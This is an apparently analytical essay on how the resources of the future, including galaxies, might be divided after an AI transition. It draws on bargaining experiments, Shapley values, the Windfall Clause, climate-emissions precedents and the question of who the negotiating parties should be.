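In the 1985 experiment, pairs played the strategy game Nim for the same advantage and read in their instructions that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs split the money equally. The winners took $12.52 on average, close to Nash's prediction.

This may help explain why the subjects in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, who were assigned their fallbacks at random, made so little use of them. Rivals might also be more willing to concede to a firm that had spent years building its lead.

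Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that telling people they have earned something could prompt them to act selfishly. They therefore also ran an experiment with no contest, in which each person could divide $10 with a stranger and nobody, including the experimenters, could find out who had left what. About two thirds left nothing, and only 2 of the 36 left half. Some of the generosity in other experiments may therefore come from people's concern about how they look to others. That concern might restrain a firm that needs public approval, but it would be weaker in a firm that no longer needed it.

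Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, separated earned claims from bargaining power. They paired 90 students in Vienna and gave them a general knowledge quiz. The better scorer in each pair earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. In most cases, the experimenters then announced that only 2,050 points were available, too few to honour both claims. Each pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division, and both students would get nothing if they failed.

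The claims no longer had any legal or strategic force, and with equal fallbacks the standard bargaining solutions would give an even split. Yet the quiz winners got 60.5 per cent on average, and only 11 per cent of the agreements were equal. Before the talks, the students had privately said what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The winners' answers averaged 64 per cent for the winner, and even the losers' averaged 61.6 per cent.

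Disagreement about fairness also slowed the talks. Pairs who reached a deal took an average of 737 seconds when the winner thought the winner deserved a larger share than the loser thought fair, compared with 435 seconds when the winner thought the winner deserved a smaller share than the loser did. Around the AI transition, the builders and everyone else may disagree much more about what the builders have earned, so their talks could take longer or fail even where a deal would benefit both sides.

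In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues examined whether people distinguish the results of someone's choices from the results of luck. They gave 96 Norwegian business students 300 kroner each and randomly assigned each student a rate of return that would double or quadruple whatever they invested. The students chose how much to invest, and each then proposed how to divide the combined proceeds with another student.

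Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and another invests 100 at the low rate. They produce 800 and 200 kroner, a total of 1,000. The study compared three ideas of a fair division:

| Fairness ideal | First student | Second student | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| In proportion to investment | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
| Each keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

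More than half of the students therefore thought that a larger investment could justify a larger share, but fewer than a fifth thought the same about a lucky rate of return. Cappelen and colleagues had to estimate these figures statistically because most students also favoured themselves. On average, the students offered the other person only 27 per cent.

If people judge AI developers in the same way, they may accept some reward for work and investment but not for having been in the right place when the technology became possible. They might judge developers more harshly than the students, who had not endangered anyone or built on work by people outside the experiment. These judgements don't settle whether a reward is fair, because most people could be wrong.

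### Contribution in a close race

A firm's contribution could mean the difference its participation makes. Suppose firms A and B could each build the same system, worth 100 units, and both would need publicly available knowledge and data (D). Without A, B would build the system and the total would still be 100. A's *marginal contribution* to the whole group is therefore zero, and so is B's. D's is 100, because neither firm can build anything without it.

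It seems odd to say that the two firms contributed nothing, since at least one of them has to do the work. Marginal contributions can also add up to more than there is to share. If B did not exist, A and D would each have a marginal contribution of 100, for a total of 200, but only 100 units would be available.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds to the value the group can produce. The *Shapley value* is a contributor's average credit over all the possible orders of joining. With A, B and D there are six:

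| Order of joining | Whose arrival adds the 100 units |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | D |
| A, D, B | D |
| B, A, D | D |
| B, D, A | D |
| D, A, B | A |
| D, B, A | B |

D gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 66.7. A and B have 16.7 each.

Each firm's share falls as more rivals enter the race. A firm gets credit only if D comes first and that firm comes second. With *n* equally capable firms, each has a Shapley value of 100/(n(n + 1)). A single firm would get 50 units, but each of five firms would get 3.3, leaving 83.3 for D. If several firms are only months apart, each has a weak claim to have made the future possible, however impressive its work.

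Winning the race hardly changes this. Suppose A would finish a year before B, and the delay would reduce the value of the system from 100 to 98. A's Shapley value is then 17.3 and B's is 16.3. A gets only one unit more than B for finishing first, whereas a race for control could give it everything.

A safer system makes a much bigger difference. If A's system would certainly work and B's had an even chance of destroying everything, a group without A could produce an expected 50 units instead of 100. The Shapley value would then be 33.3 for A, 8.3 for B and 58.3 for D.

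These figures depend on how we count the contributors. If we treat public knowledge and training data as two separate contributors, both essential, they get 41.7 each and the firms get 8.3 each. D's total rises from 66.7 to 83.3, although the technology hasn't changed. We could divide D further, into chip research, mathematics, books and so on, until almost nothing was left for the firms.

The firms could object that nobody has to pay for public knowledge. Using a theorem takes nothing from the mathematician who proved it, and many authors published their work for anyone to use. If D is free, A and B can each produce the 100 units alone, and the Shapley value gives them 50 each. But if the knowledge is free to everyone, the firm that exploits it first has no obvious right to keep the value of that knowledge for itself. For training data, *Democratising AI* regards it as an open question whether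 and how people should receive further compensation as AI systems continue to produce value.

It is also unclear who would collect D's share. Many of the people who created the knowledge are dead, and their contributions are mixed together. One could treat D as a common inheritance and divide its share equally among everyone alive, or keep part of it for future generations.

The public has less bargaining power than its contribution would suggest. It would be in a strong position if it could refuse to take part, but nobody can withdraw a theorem or a book that the firms already have. The public could therefore have a claim to two thirds of the value but get almost nothing if negotiations failed.

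### Rewarding people for a good outcome

Even if the builders deserve nothing extra, the promise of a larger share might lead people to act better before the transition. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has compared four ways to divide resources after a successful transition by asking what each would encourage now.

One way to divide the future is in proportion to control over present resources, such as AI systems. Hubinger rejects this because the outcome would be a moral catastrophe if the people in control used their resources badly. It would also encourage people to seek personal control over AI systems instead of making those systems safe. Equal shares for everyone alive would remove this incentive, but he objects that present people would become oligarchs over future ones. People might also try to gain influence by spreading their ideals or having more children who shared them.

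Under his third option, AI systems with the right goals would direct resources to wherever they created the most value, without favouring people who already exist. This comes close to Hubinger's ideal, but it offers people alive today no reward for helping, and they might not agree to it. His fourth option would reward people in proportion to the social value of their actions, judged in hindsight. He thinks this gives the best incentives, though people who did great good in the past might not use a share of the galaxies well. He tentatively prefers a mixture of the last two options and expects that a well-designed superintelligence could find something better.

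One reply is that the fourth option could encourage reckless attempts to be the person who saves the world. Suppose someone can lead a project with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, or step aside for a rival whose chance is 15 per cent. If whoever saves the world gets *R* shares and every other survivor gets one, leading is worth 0.1*R* to a selfish person and stepping aside is worth 0.15. A selfish person will therefore lead if *R* is more than 1.5, even though this lowers everyone's chance of survival.

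Penalties would not solve the problem, because after a failure nobody would be alive to impose them. Reducing the shares of people who took large risks might not work either if the judges look only at results. A plan may have a 20 per cent chance of success because it would almost always work if its designer's theory of AI were right, and almost never if the theory were wrong. Once the plan has succeeded, it looks as if it had been safe all along. The judges would have to assess what the designer had good reason to believe at the time, and overconfident people would try to persuade them that the danger had been small.

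A cap on the rewards would be simpler. In the example, the selfish person would step aside if the largest reward were less than 1.5 ordinary shares. But the closer the two projects' chances are, the lower the cap must be. If the chances were 10 and 11 per cent, the cap would have to be below 1.1 shares. A low cap also means that someone who makes a great sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe gets little more than everyone else.

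An argument from incentives can justify only as much reward as it takes to get the work done. Suppose a firm would build a safe system for a reward of 5 units. Giving it 50 would achieve nothing more, and the extra 45 might draw other firms into a race in which each cuts corners on safety.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to limit what the builders of AI keep while still rewarding them. Under their Windfall Clause, a firm would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly and help repair the harm AI caused, for instance by supporting people who lost their jobs.

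The amount would depend on the firm's profits as a proportion of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profits. Even if a firm's profits equalled all of world output, which is impossible, it would owe only 47 per cent and could keep 53 per cent, compared with the 16.7 per cent that the Shapley value gives each firm in the two-firm example. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the rates this low partly so that firms would always have a reason to earn more and could stay competitive with rivals that had not signed.

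The promise would cost a firm little when it signed, because the firm would be unlikely to make such profits and any payment would be decades away. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to share options, which may be worth little when a company issues them and billions when the holder uses them. They accept that taxation might be better overall, since elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. But the Clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority, and it could send money across borders more easily than most taxes.

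A firm can share its profits without sharing control. If it donated half of its profits, it would still decide what its AI systems did, and so might determine how people used the rest of the long-term future.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that firms could use loopholes or refuse to pay. Goodwill would be an even weaker guarantee. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes robot owners making yearly transfers to everyone else because they require this of one another as a condition of cooperation. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end the payments, and Epoch AI knows of nobody who proposes relying on them. A contract is firmer as long as courts can enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall, when the promise would still be expected to cost them little. But the firms would have to pay much later, when the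 richest might be powerful enough to defy the courts.

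## Existing holdings or equal shares per person: the climate precedent

Governments have argued for more than thirty years over who may use the atmosphere, which nobody made. Global warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide humans have emitted, so any limit on warming implies a limit on future emissions, which climate scientists call a carbon budget. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could emit 1,150 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. That was about 29 years of emissions at the rate of the time.

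*Grandfathering* divides such a budget in proportion to what each country already emits. The name comes from laws that southern US states passed around 1900, which excused men from literacy tests if they or their ancestors could vote in the mid-1860s, shortly before black men in those states gained the vote. *Equal per-capita shares* divide the budget in proportion to population. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain made an early case for equal shares in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), and the philosopher Peter Singer defended them in *One World* (2002).

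Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, combined the two rules in one formula:

share = (1 − w) × emissions share + w × population share.

The weight *w* runs from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (pure equality per person). The first country below, roughly like the United States, has 13 per cent of the world's emissions and 4 per cent of its people. The second, roughly like India, has 7 per cent of emissions and 18 per cent of people.

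| Weight on population | First country's share | Second country's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 18% |

A low *w* favors any country that emits more per person than the world average. A weight of one half gives the first country more than twice as much per person as an equal division would, even though it may look like a neutral compromise. Someone who thinks past emissions create no claim has no reason to accept that compromise.

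*Contraction and convergence*, a proposal that Aubrey Meyer's Global Commons Institute developed in the 1990s, moves gradually from existing holdings to equal shares per person. The world's yearly emissions contract, while each country's share of them converges on its share of the population by an agreed date. Suppose world emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 40 years, and the first country's share of each year's total falls steadily from 13 to 4 per cent. If convergence takes 20 years, the country gets 7.75 per cent of the whole budget. If it takes 40, the country gets 10 per cent. The choice of date has much the same effect as the choice of *w*, because countries use most of the budget in the early years, when shares are still unequal.

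### The case for rewarding past use

Luc Bovens's *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) applies Locke's theory of property to the atmosphere. The early industrial countries used the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty for everyone, and built their economies around that use. Bovens argues that this can give them some claim to go on using it once it becomes scarce, much as a farmer who cleared a field when land was abundant may keep it when newcomers arrive.

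One reply appeals to Locke's own condition that people leave enough for others. Early emitters may have met this condition in 1850, but anyone who now claims 13 per cent of a shrinking carbon budget for 4 per cent of the world's population does not. Unlike the farmer, who improved the field, the emitters also made the atmosphere worse.

Carl Knight's *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) bases its argument on the costs of cutting emissions instead of on property. People in a country with high emissions usually have to give up more to reach any given lower level, because they must replace more power stations and cars. Take two equally rich countries, one emitting ten tonnes per person and the other five. If both must come down to four, the first faces the larger burden, and several theories based on how well off people are would allow it some extra emissions. Knight thinks this matters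 most among rich countries. Between a rich country and a poor one, the same theories would also count poverty, which could easily outweigh the cost of the transition. His argument can also reward a country for neglecting to cut emissions, since the second country may emit less because it paid for cleaner power stations earlier.

Simon Caney, writing before either of them, remarked in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Grandfathering gives the most to those who have already emitted the most, regardless of need. Caney also objects to equal per-capita shares. He argues that emissions matter to people only because of what they make possible, such as heating or transport, so he sees no reason to equalise them separately from everything else. A poor villager who can afford only coal may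 have a claim to emit more than a rich person with solar panels.

Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that a climate treaty must leave every state no worse off by its own judgement, since states that expect to lose will not sign. They present this as a practical limit on treaties, not as a principle of justice. Like the earlier argument from stability, this requirement sets only a minimum. A country with high emissions might accept an equal per-capita share if it feared floods and droughts enough, or demand more than its present share if it expected warming to help its farmers.

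The limit also means that if a large emitter has little to fear from warming, the countries that suffer most may have to pay it to stop harming them. Whether this is ordinary trade or extortion depends on whether the emitter was entitled to emit so much, which the treaty was supposed to settle.

### What governments did

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries agreed to limit their emissions to set percentages of their 1990 levels. The European Union's limit was 92 per cent, the United States' 93 and Japan's 94. Americans emitted roughly twice as much per person as Europeans in 1990, so nearly equal percentages preserved most of the gap. Developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

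Using 1990 as the base year had a great advantage: no country could earn a larger allowance by polluting more during the talks. It also produced odd results. Russia was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its industry had since collapsed, so it had a large surplus to sell. Several eastern European countries used earlier base years, when their factories had been busier.

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, at first gave companies nearly all their permits free, mostly based on their past emissions. Power companies still raised their prices as if they had bought the permits, and kept the extra money their customers paid. They did this because a power station that uses a €20 permit gives up the €20 it could have got by selling it, so it runs only if the price of electricity also covers that amount. Since 2013, most power stations have had to buy their permits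 at auction. Free permits may have made the scheme easier to introduce, but many of the companies did not need them to stay in business.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states stopped trying to agree on a division. Each state sets its own target and explains why it considers the target fair, so it can choose whichever measure suits it. A country with a small population can point to its small share of world emissions, while a populous country can point to its low emissions per person.

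Courts have begun to limit this freedom. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, which had not set itself a carbon budget, and noted that its plans allowed more emissions than even an equal per-capita share would. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states do not have unlimited discretion over their targets. A state's obligations under international law depend partly on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. High past emissions are therefore a reason to do more, which is the opposite of grandfathering, but the court gave no formula for converting past emissions into a share.

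Researchers have not agreed on a value of *w* either. Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, trace the wide range of published estimates to the value judgements behind them and note that this makes it harder for courts to assess a country's target. Thirty years of negotiation have produced rules that states would sign and a growing body of law about what they owe, but no agreed value of *w*.

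### The stars in proportion to wealth

The rule for space closest to grandfathering would give people stars in proportion to what they own today. *If the stars were given out today* estimates the result using the bank UBS's figures for world wealth, about $450 trillion in 2022. If humanity settles only the Milky Way, with its 100 billion stars, each star corresponds to about $4,500 of wealth. Elon Musk, whose net worth was $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars.

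An equal division among 8 billion people would give each of them 12.5 stars. Putting both figures into Raupach and colleagues' formula, with wealth in place of emissions, gives these averages:

| Net worth | Share of people | Stars each by wealth (w = 0) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | Equal shares (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.16 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 3.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
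| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 30 | 28 | 21 | 12.5 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 400 | 361 | 206 | 12.5 |

With a population weight of only *w* = 0.1, members of the poorest group get almost nine times as much as they would by wealth alone, while millionaires get about a tenth less. If people care about the order of magnitude of what they control, most of the benefit of equality comes from the first small move away from pure grandfathering.

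The amounts are much larger if humanity can reach other galaxies. With the estimate's assumed 2 × 10²¹ stars, people in even the poorest group would average billions of stars each, or about 3 per cent of a Milky Way. Whether inequality on this scale still matters depends on whether people's values are satiable or linear.

### How galaxies differ from carbon

The defences of grandfathering transfer badly to distant resources because nobody uses those resources yet. Bovens's argument depends on a history of use, and people who own houses or shares have no history of using other galaxies. Giving them galaxies because of what they own now is more like handing out emission permits according to bank balances than letting a steelworks keep its old permits.

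Nobody depends on distant galaxies either. A country that suddenly had to halve its emissions might have to close hospitals, but a country that received no galaxies could carry on as before. Knight's argument therefore gives present owners no claim to those galaxies. It could still justify protecting what people already rely on, such as their land or communications satellites. A treaty could leave Earth and its surroundings to their present owners and apply another rule to everything farther away.

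Emissions also harm other people, so a permit to emit is partly a permit to do damage. Many arguments against grandfathering rest on this harm, since the countries that emitted most in the past have caused most of the warming and may owe something for it. Settling an empty galaxy takes an opportunity from others but need not damage anything they have, and no country owes compensation for past use of galaxies. Historical complaints might still apply, because some of today's wealth came from burning coal and some from conquest.

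One argument for equal shares of the carbon budget also applies less well to space. Poor families urgently need a fair share of the carbon budget because they must burn fuel to cook, but nobody has a similar need for a galaxy. And if Caney is right that goods should not be divided in isolation, people with little on Earth might claim more than an equal share of the stars. Still, with no past use or present need to justify a departure, equality per person looks like the natural starting point among people now alive, who could then trade their shares.

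### The dispute over *AI 2040*

The most detailed recent plan of this kind starts from near equality. *AI 2040* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario covers the division of space only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario, the group moved this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

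A reader commenting on the announcement says everyone would start with a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which they could sell. One critic of the plan objects that people who were rich before AGI (AI that can do most of what humans can) could buy up the others' tickets and keep them forever. The equal division would then become close to a division by wealth, with a permanent underclass that was rich only by the standards of 2026.

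The critic's strongest point is that extra galaxies might provide longer life as well as luxury. Their energy could run the computers on which people's minds might one day live, so a person with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives also have a reason today to take reckless bets and to resist safety measures that might delay their reward. The critic credits the supplement with identifying a similar danger, that people who expected a division by bargaining power would spend the transition competing for position.

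A baseline in the past would remove much of this incentive, as it did at Kyoto. If the tickets could be exchanged only for assets that people owned in 2026, nobody could gain by grabbing more in 2035. But money is harder to trace than emissions, and the rule would entrench the inequality of 2026 more firmly.

The reader who described the tickets doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Whether there is enough depends on the price. According to the UBS figures, people with more than $1 million own about $214 trillion. If they spent a tenth of that, they could buy about 2.1 billion of the 8 billion claims at $10,000 each, or all of them at $2,500 each.

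Under the plan, poverty would give people little reason to sell. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, every citizen would receive a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That makes forced sales on the scale of the Russian vouchers less likely. People who do not care about distant galaxies might still sell cheaply, and buyers would by then be rich enough to offer far more than $10,000.

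The owner of a galaxy can sell it only once, but a country that sells its carbon permits this year gets new ones next year, so equal shares of permits give poor countries a lasting income.

The critic's first remedy is to ban people from selling, pledging or leasing their claims, as many countries do with pension rights and human organs. A complete ban would also stop people from trading distant galaxies for a piece of the Milky Way, and such trades are one of the main reasons to expect a good outcome from dividing the future. A narrower rule could let people swap one part of space for another but forbid them to sell for money or property on Earth. Rich people could then not use their present wealth to buy galaxies directly, though they could try to hide a payment behind an uneven swap.

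### Whether the claims would survive

Both sides of this dispute assume that property rights will last. *Dos Capital* lists the conditions required for today's careful investors to end up owning galaxies. Among other things, humans must remain the main owners of capital and keep investing sensibly in a world they no longer understand. Governments must never redistribute much, and everyone must respect private property indefinitely, however large the holdings become. *On Owning Galaxies* finds the expectation implausible and attributes it to "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

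The doubts apply to equal claims as well, since a ticket for two and a half galaxies has value only if it can be enforced. The plan's supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and explains why enforcement has to travel with the settlers. If one galaxy conquered another, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would then have little reason to take on the burden of punishing it.

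Such a system would protect a division by wealth just as well as an equal one. Forethought accepts that the system could lock in bad rules, and suggests delaying the probes until people have had time to reflect on the rules. Forethought also wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the nightwatchmen, perhaps by a universal vote. If voters could change ownership as well as prohibitions, large holdings might not last, because people with less than $100,000 make up 82 per cent of the population and own 13 per cent of the wealth.

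Delay matters much less for dividing galaxies than for dividing the carbon budget. A decade without a climate agreement uses up a large part of that budget, whereas the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of the galaxies out of reach each year, according to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The supplement, by the critic's account, considers releasing 10 per cent of resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. The critic would go further and at first allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years, leaving each more distant shell to a later contest or civic process. Existing wealth would then determine the division of far less than 1 per cent of the Milky Way, even if it decided the whole first allocation.

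In later rounds, equal shares per person would reward whoever has more people, a problem that climate negotiators met in a milder form. Singer suggested basing national allowances on forecasts of future population, so that a country could not gain by growing faster than expected. Around the AI transition, people might be able to copy themselves, and someone who made 8 billion copies before the next round would be entitled to half of what was divided in it. The critic proposes counting all the copies as one person, which would remove the reward for copying but not for raising thousands of children to share one's aims. A register that closed on a fixed date would remove both rewards, but it would leave everyone born after that date without a share.

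## Who the parties are: nations, firms, individuals or value communities

Suppose two nations, A and B, are dividing 100 units. Both have linear values and would get nothing without a deal, so Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Now suppose A sends two delegations, one for its north and one for its south, and any deal needs the consent of all three parties. Nash's solution now maximises the product of three gains instead of two, so each party gets 33.3 units. A's share rises to 66.7 units, although it has no more land, people or weapons. If B responds by sending three delegations, A's share falls to 40.

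The symmetry axiom requires treating parties in the same position alike, but it doesn't specify who counts as a party. Someone has to decide that before the bargaining starts, and the choice can matter more than anything the negotiators do afterwards.

### Splitting and merging

If parties can gain by splitting, they should lose by merging. Three equal parties get 33.3 units each, but if two of them merge, the merged party gets 50, or 25 for each member. John Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining as a group than alone, a result known as the *joint-bargaining paradox*. It seems paradoxical because workers form unions, and states form alliances, to become stronger.

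*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses one explanation, that people who merge exchange several rights to talk for one. In Vidal-Puga's own model, this right is a chance to propose a division. If a group of two makes proposals twice as often as a single party, the merged parties get the same 66.7 units between them as they would separately.

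Merging can reduce the parties' share by more when they are cautious. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example with one risk-neutral party and two cautious parties that have square-root utility. If all three bargain separately, the risk-neutral party gets 50 units and the cautious parties get 25 each, or 50 together. If a single representative with square-root utility bargains for the cautious parties, they get only 33.3 together. But they could instead sign a contract that divides their joint winnings so that one of them bargains as if it were risk-neutral, which works like appointing a tougher negotiator. If both can still make proposals, they then get 66.7 together.

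Another advantage of most real alliances is that their members can achieve something without the outsider. Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that merging can be profitable in such cases. Vidal-Puga gives an example in which two people can each earn 1 alone and bargain with a third over a larger total. If the pair could earn 2.5 without the third person, bargaining as one raises each member's payoff from 1.22 to 1.25. If they could earn only 2, the same as they would earn separately, bargaining as one lowers each member's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125.

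An alliance may also benefit from an outsider's uncertainty about what its members will accept. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* finds that an outsider demands less from a group of states if the group can act only unanimously. But the talks may also fail more often, which can hurt the group too.

### Weighting by population

One remedy for splitting is to give each nation the same bargaining power however many delegations it sends. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) studies a version of Nash's solution that does this. This solution raises each party's gain to the power 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of parties in its group, and maximises the product of the results. A's two delegations get 25 units each and B gets 50.

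A rule of equal shares per nation works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a nation, including whether a north and a south are one nation or two. In 1991, the Soviet Union broke up into 15 states. Under this rule, roughly the same people would have gone from one share to fifteen.

Another remedy is to weight nations by population. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) use axioms to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to *c*^α, where *c* is the number of members and α is a non-negative constant. Suppose one of two nations has four times the population of the other. The table shows what the larger nation gets if it bargains as one party, and what it gets in total if it splits into two equal parties.

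| α | Larger nation as one party | Larger nation as two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 73.9 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 88.9 |

The nation gains by splitting when α is below 1 and loses when α is above 1. When α is 1, splitting and merging make no difference, and every person counts equally. This is a good argument for weighting by population, even for someone with no prior commitment to equality.

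However, the weights apply only to the surplus. If the smaller nation has a fallback of 60 units, it keeps those 60 and gets a fifth of the other 40, for a total of 68. So population weights cannot make shares equal per person when the fallbacks are very unequal.

They also reward a party for adding people, for instance by annexing a neighbour, even if the extra people contribute nothing. Suppose A and B are individuals who can produce 100 units only together, so each gets 50. B then recruits someone who adds nothing to what any group can produce. In Vidal-Puga's model, where everyone keeps a right to talk, A's share falls to 33.3 units, B's rises to 58.3, and the recruit gets 8.3. Vidal-Puga accepts this result and argues that even someone who contributes nothing may have bargaining power. For a permanent division of the future, the result seems a better reason to count each party's people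 before the talks begin.

### Nations and their rulers

Nations are the obvious parties to a settlement because they already sign treaties and have the courts and armies to carry them out. But governments usually negotiate treaties with other governments, not with the people who disagree with those governments.

Suppose nation A has 150 people and nation B has 50. In A, 80 people hold view X and 70 hold view Y, while everyone in B holds Y. In each nation, the majority decides how to use the resources.

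| How the parties divide 100 units | Resources used for X | Resources used for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per nation | 50 | 50 |
| Nations weighted by population | 75 | 25 |
| Views weighted by number of supporters | 40 | 60 |

Only 40 per cent of the people support View X, but it gets 75 per cent of the resources when the nations are weighted by population. The 70 dissenters in A increase A's share but have no say in how A uses it.

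The extreme case is an autocracy, where one person decides how to use the nation's share. If shares are weighted by population, that person gets more by having more subjects. Today, coups, foreign pressure and death limit how long a ruler can impose his wishes. A deal that barred outsiders from interfering in each nation's part of space could remove some of those limits, and future technology might remove others. The ruler could then control the lives of far more people than have ever lived on Earth.

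The other parties could demand that everyone be free to leave and take a proportionate share of the resources with them. That would protect dissenters better than a promise of good treatment, because a ruler who mistreated people would lose resources. But it would also give the ruler a reason to reject the deal. Without a deal, there might be a race that the ruler could win, so the others would have to decide how much freedom to give up for a lower risk of war.

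Domestic politics can affect the terms even in a democracy. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that must each ratify an agreement internally. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority required for ratification. A government that needs approval from two thirds of its legislature can therefore get more than one that needs half. Inequality within the group also falls as the threshold rises, presumably because the negotiators have to satisfy more people.

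### Firms and their governments

Firms build the most advanced AI systems, so talks without them might overlook facts that only their engineers know. A firm can commit itself through contracts more quickly than a state can ratify a treaty. But it relies on a state to enforce those contracts, and the same state can tax it, regulate it or take it over. If a firm became strong enough to ignore its government, it would no longer need the courts, but its partners could no longer use them to hold it to its contracts.

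Giving seats to firms as well as states can count the same power twice. If the United States, China and six American developers took part as equals, seven of the eight parties would be American. If all fallbacks were zero and each party valued units linearly, Nash's solution would give the American parties 87.5 of the 100 units. Chinese firms could ask for seats too, and the division would then start to depend on how many companies each country has.

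A firm's managers also owe duties mainly to its owners. Most people own no shares in any AI developer, and those who do may hold them through a pension fund that votes on their behalf. A bargain among firms would therefore leave out most of humanity, including many people whose work the firms used.

### Individuals and the Russian vouchers

Making individuals the parties avoids silencing dissenters, because each person could use a share according to their own values. But eight billion people can't negotiate a single agreement if each has a veto. Forethought notes that anyone in a collective deal can hold out for better terms, and that coordination gets harder as the number of parties grows. In practice, states would have to negotiate and enforce a settlement that gave the shares to individuals.

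Russia tried something similar from October 1992, when the government began giving almost every citizen, about 148 million people, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Consumer prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and few people could judge what a factory was worth. The vouchers also had an expiry date, so holders could not wait long for better information, and many sold cheaply.

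Voucher sales were only part of the reason ownership became so concentrated. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own company's shares on favourable terms, and managers often ended up in control. In 1995, the government also let a few bankers acquire large stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metal companies in exchange for loans to the state. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented either.

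Individuals with claims to galaxies might therefore need both protection from bad trades and a government that didn't give the best resources to insiders. Most people could do little to hold the government to this once it no longer needed their labour or taxes. Equal shares for individuals would also leave out animals and anyone not yet born.

### Value communities

If the main disagreement is about what the future should contain, value communities seem the most natural parties. In the example of A and B, treating the supporters of each view as a party gave them 40 and 60 units, in proportion to their numbers. The 70 dissenters in A could pool their resources with the people in B who agreed with them. Communities could also trade directly over what they care about.

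Nobody keeps a list of who belongs to each value community, and many people hold several views. The same person could be a Buddhist, a conservationist and a utilitarian. We could let everyone divide one vote among the communities they support, so that nobody counts more than once. This would make it harder for a community to gain by splitting in two, but people might vote strategically or join a community only while it was useful to them. Setting the weights in a random-dictator lottery would raise the same difficulty.

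It is also unclear who could speak for a community. The pope can speak for the Catholic Church, but many Catholics disagree with him, and no one has the authority to accept terms for everyone who cares about animals. If a self-appointed leader signed a deal, the other members could reasonably say they had never agreed to it. A community also has no police force or territory, so it would depend on a state or an AI system to defend its share.

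People with unformed or unpopular views could lose out. People who have not yet decided what the future should contain belong to no obvious community, and those who live under censorship may be unable to join one. Groups that already have clear ideologies and good organisation would have an advantage, but this is no evidence that their values are better.

### Dividing territory or sharing a decision-maker

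Whoever the parties are, they could each take a separate part of space or share control of one system that manages all of it. In a reply to finm's post, OscarD proposed a joint superintelligence in which the United States and China would each have a certain amount of influence in a "moral parliament". OscarD thinks moral trades would be easier within one such system than between two separate powers. Another reader adds that a joint system could present a united front to any alien civilisations.

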